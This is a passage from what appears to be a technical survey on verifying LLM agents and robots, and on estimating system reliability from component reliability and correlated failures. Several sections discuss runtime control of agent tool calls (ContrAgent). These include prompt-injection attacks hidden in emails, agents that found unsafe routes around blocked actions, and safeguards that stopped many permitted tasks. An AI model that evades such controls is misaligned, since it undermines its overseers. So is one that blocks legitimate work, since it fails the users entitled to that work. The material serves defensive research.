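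An experiment in September 2026 used published methods to generate updates and kept the language model, Qwen3-32B, fixed. It paired updates to different parts of the harness and ran each task four times: with neither update, with each one alone and with both. A pair counted only if the agent behaved safely in the first three cases and neither update alone made it worse at the task. The pair failed if the agent did something unsafe with both updates and the record of the run showed that the combination was responsible.

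| Benchmark | Pairs that counted | Unsafe together | Triples that counted | Unsafe only as a triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14%) | 138 | 15 (11%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18%) | not tested | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

In total, 43 pairs were unsafe. In the 18 unsafe triples, each update and each pair of updates was safe on its own, so testing every pair would have missed these failures. The rates depend heavily on which tasks and updates are tested, and 11 pairs are too few for a meaningful percentage. The study therefore shows that such failures happen without an attacker, but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

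Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If a harness holds ten versions each of its memories, instructions and tools, there are 300 pairs and 1,000 triples that combine different parts. With a hundred versions of each, there are more than a million combinations, and each new version adds over 10,000.

In Bob's case, a contract could replace these tests. The system could add a person to the group only if that person may see every stored account, and add an account only if everyone in the group may see it. Updates must run one at a time, each checking the harness as it is at that moment. If two updates both checked the old version before either took effect, both would pass and Bob would get access, just as the two agents overspent their budget.

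Such a contract is possible because the connection between the group and the accounts is a written rule. In an LLM agent, many connections are not written anywhere, because everything reaches the model as one text. Zhang and colleagues use a second language model to judge which items are likely to interact, and check an action only when all the items in a suspected interaction are present. This missed 3 of the 43 unsafe pairs, while checking every action missed 1 but added three to five times as much time. Selective checking is a good trade-off for finding faults, but a proof that includes the connections needs a complete list of them, which a language model's judgement of likely interactions cannot provide.

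## Verifying systems whose parts need different methods

Assume-guarantee checking needs a computer-searchable model of each component, but many systems contain a part that has no such model. A warehouse robot may combine a rule-based program that decides where to go, control code that steers the wheels and a neural network that recognises forklifts in camera images. Model checking suits the rule-based program because it makes a limited number of choices. The control code handles continuous quantities such as speed, so engineers analyse it with equations. The neural network has no rules to inspect, and engineers mostly test it on many images.

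Even a single component may need more than one verification method. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier project in which a model checker could not verify a rover's route planner on maps larger than 4 × 4 squares. The team then proved the same properties for maps of any size, but only for a simplified version of the planner.

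### Checking what the agent decides

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, separate the decision-making agent from everything else. Their agents follow the belief-desire-intention model. To prove that nothing bad ever happens, an engineer would need a model of the agent, the control system and the physical world together. Dennis and colleagues prove a narrower claim, in which B means "the agent believes":

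```
whole system:   G ¬bad
agent alone:    G B ¬bad
```

To check the second claim, they run the agent's actual program in a model checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). The engineer first lists every belief that the agent could receive from outside, which is usually possible by reading the code that supplies them. Whenever the agent acts, a stand-in for the environment supplies a random selection from the list, and the model checker explores every possible selection. The result therefore holds however the world behaves, provided that the list is complete and that beliefs change only when the agent acts. Because of the second assumption, the check could miss a fault caused by information that arrives while the agent is reasoning.

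In a small example, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person buried in rubble. Using AJPF, Dennis and colleagues showed that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe that it has visited all nine squares. This says nothing yet about real people or real squares. To show that the robot finds the person, they added three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when it is in the person's square.
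- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person stays in one square.

An automatic theorem prover then derived the conclusion. Without the third assumption, the proof fails because the person might always be in a square the robot has just left.

The model check covers the robot's choices, and the assumptions cover its sensors, its motors and the person. A robot with a dead camera would still pass the model check, then visit all nine squares, conclude that the area is empty and leave. Engineers have to support the assumptions by other means, such as testing the camera, but they know exactly which assumptions need support.

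Dennis and colleagues add a second robot that lifts rubble, and check each robot separately. The searcher tells the lifter when it finds a person, and the lifter frees the person when it receives the message. If messages arrive, the two results together show that the lifter will eventually believe that anyone the searcher has found is free.

### Satellites with broken fuel lines

A more realistic case involves satellites in low Earth orbit, which can communicate with a given ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass and so have to handle some faults themselves. The satellite's agent must move it to a position in the middle of a line. The agent requests a plan from the control software, carries it out and then holds the satellite in position. Each of the satellite's three thrusters has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch to the other if one breaks.

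| Thrusters that could break | What the check proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| Any of the three | The agent eventually believes this, or it believes a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Only thruster x | The agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

All three results assume that the control software supplies a plan on request and that carrying it out leads the agent to believe it is in position. The third also assumes that switching fuel lines works and that no break forces the agent to give up. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove the third result for all three thrusters, but the automaton was too large to build in a reasonable time. Isolating the agent reduces state explosion but does not remove it, because the number of combinations of incoming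 beliefs also grows quickly. The researchers had to limit the inputs in most experiments, and they list which ones each check included.

The model checking still found cases that testing had missed. The team had run the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures, and on physical satellite models in a laboratory. The cases AJPF found involved information that changed unusually fast. For example, a thruster that the agent had just repaired might break again, or a report of a new break might arrive after the agent had abandoned the manoeuvre. The developers added plans for these cases.

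Dennis and colleagues also checked a leader agent that assigns positions to four satellites. They limited its inputs to messages that the other agents' programs can send, so the result does not cover corrupted messages or messages from a malicious outsider.

### A contract and a method for each part

The other parts of a robot need verification too. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) applies several methods to a simulation of NASA's Mars rover. Messages between Earth and Mars take 4 to 24 minutes, so a rover that made its own decisions could work much faster. The simulated rover has an agent that patrols three places, skips any with high radiation and should keep the arm and mast closed in strong wind. The software runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages.

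| Part | Method | One of the properties |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making agent | AJPF, on the program itself | If the agent sets off for place A, it eventually believes it is there |
| The agent's response to sensor readings | Dafny, a tool for proving that code meets stated conditions | The agent selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | A node that sends a goal eventually receives a result |
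| The running simulation | Run-time monitors | Wind and radiation readings are positive |

Only the first row concerns a proof about the program that runs. The researchers built the Dafny and FDR4 models by hand and used runtime monitors to check that the simulation satisfied assumptions in the Dafny model.

The four sets of results also don't form a proof about the rover. The agent can hardly learn that it has arrived unless the wheels report a result. The FDR4 model covers that reporting, but no rule connects the model to the agent's beliefs. Cardoso and colleagues left linking these results for future work.

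Luckcuck and colleagues, who include the whole Curiosity team, provide such rules. They give every node a contract. The simplest rule connects nodes in a row, with F again meaning "eventually":

```
each node:   assumption → F guarantee
each link:   guarantee of one node → assumption of the next
-----------------------------------------------------------
whole row:   first assumption → F last guarantee
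```

Two more rules cover a node that sends its outputs to several others and a node that receives inputs from several. The engineer then chooses a verification method for each node based on its contract.

Their main example is a simulated rover that inspects 12 points in a nuclear waste store and must return to the entrance if the radiation is too high. They reduce its many nodes to four: localisation, navigation, a radiation sensor and the agent. Suppose the sensor's contract guarantees a "red" signal at dangerous levels, the agent's contract guarantees an order to return after "red", and the navigation contract guarantees that the rover carries out the order. The first rule then shows that a dangerous level eventually brings the rover back to the entrance. An engineer could prove that the agent meets its contract but only test whether the sensor does. The deduction would still be valid,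 but the conclusion would be no more certain than the results of the sensor tests.

The conclusion sets no deadline for the return, but Luckcuck and colleagues expect engineers to add precise times later. The rule for nodes with several inputs assumes that outputs stay available once a node has produced them. An agent that needs both a position and a radiation level might therefore combine a new level with an old position and record the danger in the wrong place. The engineer must check that the assumption fits the robot.

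Engineers apply the rules by hand, and the rules exclude circular dependencies between contracts. The step from a contract to a method is often informal, because a test engineer reads the contract and decides what to test. Luckcuck and colleagues also allow engineers to leave out nodes from libraries with a good record. This makes the work manageable, but part of the argument then relies on the libraries' reputation.

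As a safeguard, the VANDA tool generates a run-time monitor from each contract. The monitors check guarantees but not assumptions, so if navigation fails to reach a point, a monitor can report the failure but not whether faulty software or a blocked corridor caused it.

### What to check again after a change

When a part changes in a system with many contracts and methods, repeating every check may take too long. Johnson, Sinha and colleagues (2015), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Dependable Adaptation of Evolving System Architectures*, use agents to decide which checks to repeat. Their Agent Verification Engine creates one agent for each component, which stores a model of the component, the property it should have and the latest result. For a component with no inner parts, the agent calls a verification tool. For a composed component, it first collects the properties and results of the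 inner components and passes them to the tool as assumptions.

When a component changes, its agent repeats the check and notifies the agent of the component that contains it. That agent collects the new result, repeats its own check and notifies the next agent, and so on up to the whole system. In the cylinder example, a new classification component would require three checks: of the component, of agent A and of the system. The method saves more work in larger systems. If a system is divided into four parts, each of those into four, and each of those into four again, it has 85 components including itself, but a change to one of the smallest requires only four checks.

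If someone adds a component, the agent of the containing component creates an agent for it, gets new plans that include it and repeats its own check. If someone removes a component, the containing component's agent deletes the old result, gets new plans and repeats its check.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that designers could save more work by having an agent send a notification only when its component stops meeting its requirements. Taken literally, this policy would leave outdated results in the system. If a faulty component were repaired, its agent would send nothing, and the containing component's agent would keep using the old failure result. Sending a notification whenever the result or the property changes would avoid this and still save checks.

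The engine also needs notice when a component changes, along with a new model of that component. An operator who puts a different language model behind the same agent card provides neither the notice nor the new model.

### Contracts for tool calls

An engineer cannot use AJPF on a language model, but can specify how the model may use tools. The previous section described contracts for an agent that issues refunds, from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. The system in that paper, ContrAgent, turns each contract into automata, which are machines with a fixed set of states that read tool calls one at a time. The rule "no refund before a policy check" becomes:

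| State | The agent proposes a policy check | The agent proposes a refund | The agent proposes anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not checked | Allow and move to "checked" | Block | Allow |
| Checked | Allow | Allow | Allow |

ContrAgent runs each proposed call through the automata before the tool runs. If a call would break a contract, the software blocks it, leaves the automata unchanged and returns the reason to the model, for example that it must check the policy first. Ordinary code tests numeric conditions, such as a refund limit of $42, and passes only the result to the automaton.

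Each contract has one automaton for its assumption and another for its guarantee, so a report can show whether a fault lies with the agent or its surroundings. For a liveness property, such as the rule that a confirmation must follow every refund, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any missing confirmation at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't send it.

The researchers tested ContrAgent live on only one of their four benchmarks, SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks in seven areas such as banking and healthcare. Written procedures permit some of the tasks and forbid others. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, the results were:

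| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second model judges every call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Both alternatives blocked forbidden tasks but also stopped many permitted ones. However, the 98 per cent may not carry over to other tasks. When the team replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by 23 models, the same contracts flagged only about 75 per cent of them, and 55 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers attribute the misses to rules that the contracts did not cover.

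The other three benchmarks used recorded runs. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads, such as emails. ContrAgent would have reduced the rate of successful attacks across 22 models from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. But the contracts used the benchmark's reference answers to identify legitimate recipients, and a company would have to specify those recipients itself. A second set of contracts reduced the rate to 1.7 per cent, but the researchers had derived these contracts from the same attacks, so that figure is weak evidence of how well they would stop new ones.

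R-Judge contains 571 records of agents' behaviour, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent flagged 87 per cent of the unsafe records, and 97 per cent of its flags were correct. In τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed between 25 and 60 per cent of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the area, but it completed none in all four without breaking at least one rule. Nearly all the successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the model completed between 19 and 59 per cent of tasks in all four attempts while following the other rules.

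A language model drafted the contracts from policy documents, and people reviewed them. The review matters because an automaton enforces a contract even if it is wrong. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning.

They also describe a study in which 94 per cent of unsafe actions were blocked, but agents found other unsafe routes. In most settings, they completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. ContrAgent did far better on SOPBench, perhaps partly because it gives the model explanations, but nobody has compared the two systems directly. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain, because each claim relies on one or two studies.

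ContrAgent's guarantee covers the calls it lets through, whichever model proposes them. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it still blocked 98 per cent of forbidden tasks, while the rate for the agent that had the procedure only in its instructions fell from 94 to 45 per cent. But ContrAgent also completed fewer tasks, 68 per cent instead of 90, because the contracts cannot make a model more capable. The contracts also don't cover what the model writes. Of the AgentDojo attacks ContrAgent missed, 82 per cent involved no malicious tool call, and some of these only changed the agent's reply to the user.

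### Three layers of probabilistic contracts

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue in their position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026) that checks at a single point are never enough for agents that act in the physical world. Their example is a care robot controlled by a language model. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that the residents are well, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting.

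The first layer compares the model's plan with the request and the rules before the robot observes anything. It would reject a plan to go through a bathroom with the cameras on. The second layer checks whether the robot may operate in the current conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and lets the robot use a dim corridor at reduced speed. The third layer acts continuously while the robot moves. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

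Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption, and each guarantee holds with a certain probability. Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative probabilities of 95, 90 and 92 per cent. At least 77 per cent of runs are then safe, because even if the failures never overlap, they affect only 5 + 10 + 8 = 23 per cent of runs. An engineer who knows how often each layer succeeds in runs that have passed the earlier layers can multiply those rates instead. With illustrative rates of 94 and 96 per cent for the later layers, this gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 86 per cent.

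The illustrative numbers are not all consistent. Bensalem and colleagues assume that any two layers fail together in 2 per cent of runs, which would mean that the second layer succeeds in about 92 per cent of the runs that pass the first, not 94. They also present a formula based on these joint failures as a lower limit, but it gives 83.0 per cent, which is higher than the 82.6 per cent they calculate exactly from the same inputs. The 77 per cent figure does not depend on these joint failures.

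Bensalem and colleagues argue for exactly three layers because the necessary information becomes available at three different times. Nobody can know before the visit whether Room 15 will be in use, or before the robot moves whether someone will step in front of it. This is a good reason to check at all three times, but a weaker reason to have three separate components. They would count a single program that made all three checks in order as three hidden layers, so their claim that fewer cannot work is partly a matter of definition. Their practical case for separating the layers is stronger, because auditors can then examine each one and measure its success rate. The third layer would add little for an agent that only books courses and has no moving parts.

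Nobody has yet built and tested the whole architecture, and it covers only single agents. The first layer checks a plan against a human's request, but a message from another agent could mislead the model without containing any forbidden instruction. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces instructions back to an authorised person.

The three probabilities also depend on the language model to different degrees. The first is the probability that a plan that passes the check is really acceptable, so it depends on the plans the model tends to write. The limit on the arm's force comes from the physics of the arm, so it applies to any command from any model, as long as the physics is described accurately. Even so, Bensalem and colleagues would measure all three probabilities again after changing the model. A new model might send the robot into crowded corridors more often, and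 a force limit does not prevent every collision.

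## Calculating system reliability from component reliability

The figure of 86 per cent for the care robot is valid only if somebody has measured each later layer in runs that passed the earlier ones. Engineers usually know something simpler, which is how often each component succeeds when they test it alone. For a system that needs every component to succeed, the product rule turns these figures into an estimate:

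```
system reliability = r1 × r2 × ... × rn
```

If all ten of a system's steps must succeed and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the whole system succeeds 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of the time. For the system to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time. Multiplying the success rates assumes that every component runs exactly once and that components fail independently, and both assumptions are often false.

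### Components that run more than once

How often a component runs can depend on the request. *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* (Cheung, 1980) accounts for this by including the probabilities that one component passes control to another. Suppose the Advisor drafts a correct plan 95 per cent of the time, the Registrar handles it correctly 98 per cent, and a third component, the Notifier, sends the student a correct confirmation 99 per cent. In 30 per cent of cases a course is full, and the Registrar returns the plan to the Advisor for revision. Any mistake makes the run a failure.

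Write a, r and n for the probability that the run ends well once the Advisor, the Registrar or the Notifier takes over:

```
a = 0.95 × r
r = 0.98 × (0.7 × n + 0.3 × a)
n = 0.99
```

Substituting the last two lines into the first gives a = 0.645 + 0.279a, so a is about 0.895. The product rule gives a higher value, 0.922, because it leaves out the chances to fail that each return to the Advisor brings. Summing over the possible routes also gives about 0.895. The run succeeds with no returns with probability 0.645, with one return with probability 0.180, with two with probability 0.050, and so on.

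For larger systems, an engineer builds a matrix Q whose entry in row i and column j is the reliability of component i multiplied by the probability that it passes control to component j. The system's reliability is the entry of (I − Q)⁻¹ in the first row and last column, multiplied by the reliability of the last component.

Reliability also depends on the users. If 60 per cent of requests are for a full course, as they might be in the first week of term, the same three components succeed only 83.5 per cent of the time. Cheung observed that software with known errors can still be reliable for people whose requests avoid the defective parts. Designers can also use the calculation to find where an improvement would help most. Making the Advisor one percentage point more reliable adds 1.3 points to the system's reliability, while the same improvement to the Notifier adds 0.9, because the Notifier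 runs only once.

Handovers can also fail. *Software Reliability Model for Modular Program Structure* (Littlewood, 1979) gives transfers between modules their own failure rates. If each handover in the example fails 1 per cent of the time, the system's reliability falls from 0.895 to 0.871. LLM agents often hand over work in prose, so a designer should not assume this rate is zero.

The calculation still assumes that each pass through a component succeeds or fails independently of earlier passes. An Advisor that understood a student's request the first time will probably understand it again when revising the plan. If revisions never went wrong after a correct first draft, the loop would not lower the system's success rate, which would be 92.2 per cent.

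### When two agents fail together

Suppose two agents each succeed in 90 per cent of cases, and both fail in 90 per cent of the cases where at least one fails. If b is the probability that both fail, then at least one fails with probability 0.1 + 0.1 − b. So b = 0.9 × (0.2 − b), which makes b about 0.095. If the failures were independent, b would be 0.01.

| | Independent failures | Failures that mostly coincide |
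|---|---|---|
| Both agents fail | 1% | 9.5% |
| A chain that needs both succeeds | 81% | 89.5% |
| A backup system that needs only one succeeds | 99% | 90.5% |

A chain is more reliable when its components tend to fail in the same runs, because the same number of failures then spoils fewer runs. A backup is almost useless in that case, since it raises reliability only from 90 to 90.5 per cent, and even that gain requires a way to tell which of the two answers is right.

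Without knowing how failures overlap, an engineer can still set the kind of lower limit that gave 77 per cent for the care robot, and an upper limit for failures that coincide as much as possible:

```
max(0, r1 + ... + rn − (n − 1))  ≤  system reliability  ≤  smallest of r1 ... rn
```

For the two agents, this gives a range from 0.8 to 0.9. The range widens quickly with more components. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) notes that for four components at 0.75, the guaranteed minimum is 0, although the product of their reliabilities is 0.316. Each component fails in a quarter of the runs, so if no two fail in the same run, every run has a failure. The system's reliability could be anything from 0 to 0.75.

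### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The classic test of whether components fail independently used ordinary software. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the system runs every version, and a voter picks the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority should almost never be wrong.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

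Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. If the versions failed independently, their individual failure rates would lead us to expect about 126 tests on which two or more failed. There were 1,255, and on two of them eight versions failed. Versions from different universities also failed on the same tests.

Many of the shared mistakes were errors of geometry. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults appeared in two or more versions, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts were hardest. Evidently, people who work separately can still have trouble with the same parts of a problem.

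Knight and Leveson tested one small problem with mostly inexperienced programmers. They concluded only that a calculation based on independence may overestimate reliability, not that voting is useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software requires. If a system is allowed to fail only once in a billion runs, a million tests cannot show whether joint failures are rare enough.

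*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Pairing 23 harness-and-model combinations with three programming languages produced 69 programs, and 48 of them passed the 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

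Ron and colleagues also formed every trio of programs and let each trio vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, which they regard as strong evidence that the method is useful with coding agents. But one program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and voting helped mostly by protecting against picking that program. It failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. If the programs had failed independently, the trios would have averaged about 0.3 failures.

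*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming problems and twelve models, so its result depends less on one specification. A single program was fully correct 88 per cent of the time, a vote among three 90 per cent and a vote among five 91 per cent. The vote among five achieved 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given, and 24 per cent when all five programs came from the same model. Using different programming languages helped a little, but changing the style of the instructions made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed.

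### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Failing on the same question is worse when the models also choose the same wrong answer, because a vote then favours that answer. In a test of fifteen models on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so the vote missed some correct answers that individual models had given.

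Different companies' models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined two collections of test results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to give the same answer more often when both were wrong.

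Nogueira and colleagues, by contrast, found that in programs the failures of stronger models looked less like those of other models. The two findings need not conflict, because one concerns which wrong option two models choose when both are wrong, and the other concerns whether they fail on the same tests. But an engineer cannot assume that better models will fail either more or less independently, and has to measure the overlap on the task in question.

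*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors, but it used only 46 questions, and the result was not statistically significant.

### What sharing a model does to two agents

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* measures the overlap between agents that work together. Its contracts contain hard rules, which an agent must never break, and soft rules, which it may break briefly if it recovers. An agent satisfies a contract at level (p, δ, k) if both of these statements are true:

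- With probability at least p, it keeps every hard rule throughout the session.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it keeps falls below 1 − δ, it returns to that share within k steps.

Suppose the Registrar's contract has p = 0.95, δ = 0.2 and k = 2. In at least 95 per cent of sessions, the Registrar must never book a place without a plan. Also in at least 95 per cent of sessions, it must recover within two steps whenever it keeps fewer than 80 per cent of its soft rules, such as replying in the agreed format. An earlier version of the framework multiplied the values of p for the agents in a chain and for the handovers between them. This assumes that the agents and handovers fail independently, which the earlier work had not tested.

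To test it, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions. In each, one agent began a retail or financial task and another continued it. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had followed its hard rules, rather than a language model. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B and failed in 38 to 39 per cent of missions. The second ran on the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or a Google model, for 6,000 missions each.

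| Model of the second agent | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both would fail if independent | Both fail, as a share of missions where either does | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different company) | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% | 107 |

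When the same model filled both places in the chain, the chain succeeded in 59.7 per cent of missions, compared with 38.1 per cent under the product rule. If two agents with this pattern of failures backed each other up, at least one would succeed in 64 per cent of missions, not the 85 per cent expected if their failures were independent.

Part of the overlap could come from the handover, since a bad result from the first agent can spoil the second agent's work. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also tested agents that worked in parallel without seeing each other's output. They found the same pattern, so shared weaknesses must explain at least some of the overlap.

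Changing the model reduced the association in every arrangement tested, while changing the company as well made no reliable difference. The share of coinciding failures was higher with a model from another company, at 79.4 per cent against 73.6, but this comparison is misleading because Ministral 8B is a weaker model that often fails alone, which lowers its share. The odds ratio avoids this problem because it does not depend on how often each agent fails overall. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails by the odds that it fails when the first succeeds. By that measure, the two replacements differ by no more than chance could explain.

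Before running the missions, Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that the association would fall with each step away from the shared model, but they reported that this prediction failed. They also disclosed that they chose the odds ratio as their main measure for this comparison after seeing the results. With only one replacement model of each kind, the experiment provides little evidence about companies in general. The replacements also differ from Mistral Small in ability, which may explain some of the benefit of changing the model.

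The problem also occurs with much stronger agents. In 1,901 further missions, Grok 4.5 went first and failed only 33 times, but the second agent also failed in all 33 of those missions. The handover may be the main cause here, because these agents worked in sequence.

### A floor from joint measurements

The product rule may be wrong, and a floor of 0 is useless. An engineer can get a more useful floor by measuring how often components succeed together. Suppose three agents each succeed in 90 per cent of cases, and each pair succeeds together in 88 per cent. Then the first agent succeeds but the second fails in 2 per cent of cases, and the first succeeds but the third fails in 2 per cent. At worst these cases never overlap, so all three agents succeed in at least 90 − 2 − 2 = 86 per cent of cases. Without the figures for pairs, the floor would be 70 per cent.

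Bhardwaj and colleagues automate this reasoning. Four agents can succeed or fail in 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Their program finds the lowest probability that all four succeed, across every probability distribution over those combinations that fits the measurements, allowing for sampling error. In 717 missions with four agents on the same model, measurements of single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 0.2455. Adding measurements of every group of three raised it to 0.4116.

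All four agents succeeded in 53 per cent of those missions. An engineer who had run the four agents together could count these successes directly, and the ordinary 95 per cent lower limit for that count is about 0.50. The method is therefore useful only when the parts have run on the same cases but the complete system has not. Testing every group of three without ever running all four would be unusual.

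Assuming a standard statistical shape for the overlap and fitting it to the data can overestimate system reliability. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three components for which such a model matched the figures for every single component and every pair, but put the chance of complete success at 0.392 when the true value was 0.330. The model's lower limit should be below the true value, but with 250 missions it was below in only 72 of 200 simulations. With 2,000 missions, it was below in only 2 of 200, because the extra data made the limit more precise around the wrong number.

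Any such floor applies only to the models, tasks and connections that were measured. As with the care robot, a new model requires new measurements, which here include how its failures overlap with those of every other agent.

### A million steps by vote

By the product rule, a language model that makes an error in one step out of a thousand has effectively no chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that completed a task of this length without errors. MAKER splits the task into the smallest possible steps and has several copies of an agent vote on each one.

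The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each agent received the general strategy, the previous move and the positions of the disks, and returned only the next move and the new positions.

An answer wins the vote when it is k votes ahead of every other answer. Suppose that an agent is right with probability p and that all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap the right and wrong votes. The original sequence is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one, so those are the odds that the vote picks the right answer. An agent that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has odds of 999 to 1 alone, and nearly a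 billion to 1 with a lead of three votes. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps is then:

| Required lead | Agent right 99% of the time | Agent right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 votes | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each vote is correct 99.9 per cent of the time, increasing the lead by one vote would be enough for a task a thousand times as long.

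Splitting the task matters because voting relies on several attempts giving the same answer. If an agent got each move right 99 per cent of the time and had to produce 100 moves in each answer, only 37 per cent of its answers would be completely correct. With 1,000 moves in each answer, the figure would be about 0.004 per cent, and the system would need a vast number of attempts before the correct answer led the vote.

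Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, with a lead of three votes. The system made every move correctly.

The formula assumes that each vote is an independent draw with the same chance of being right. In an early test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. This is weak evidence of independence, because with an error rate of one in a thousand, independence predicts only about 0.01 such steps, and even a much stronger association would probably have gone unnoticed. The full run was a better test. Independence predicted at most one or two steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, but there were many more when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. MAKER therefore discarded such answers and asked the model again, which removed some of the coinciding errors.

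A shared error came close to winning the vote at step 10,241, which needed 18 votes, far more than any other step. In the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read a stack of disks from the wrong end and chose the same illegal move. But the answers recorded the new positions differently, so the system counted them as separate answers. If both had recorded the positions in the same way, the system would have counted their votes together.

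Voting lowers accuracy on a step that the model usually gets wrong. If the model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right one only 23 per cent of the time, and requiring a lead of six reduces this to 8 per cent. One such step would probably ruin the whole run, however reliable the other million steps were.

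This explains why copies of one model can correct each other's errors in MAKER but hardly at all in the missions that Bhardwaj and colleagues ran. On nearly every move of the MAKER puzzle, the model could produce the right answer and erred only at random, so another attempt was usually correct. In the retail and financial missions, a second agent with the same model mostly failed where the first had. Engineers can tell which case they face by running the same component several times on the same inputs and counting how often the runs fail on the same ones.

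The puzzle also suited the method because the strategy was known in advance and answers could be compared for an exact match. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a known strategy from insight, where the model has to find the plan itself, and leave most of the work on insight for later. To reduce coinciding errors, they suggest rewording the instructions for each vote or using different models. The results of Nogueira and colleagues favour using different models, since programs written under different styles of instruction still failed largely the same tests.

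## Detecting and containing failures while the system runs

MAKER's votes corrected occasional errors in answers that a program could compare exactly. Many other failures, such as an agent crash, a lost message or a pump that doesn't respond to a command, produce no answers to compare. Engineers can rarely prove that such failures won't happen, so they add components that detect them during the run and stop them from spreading.

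### A component with a part for emergencies

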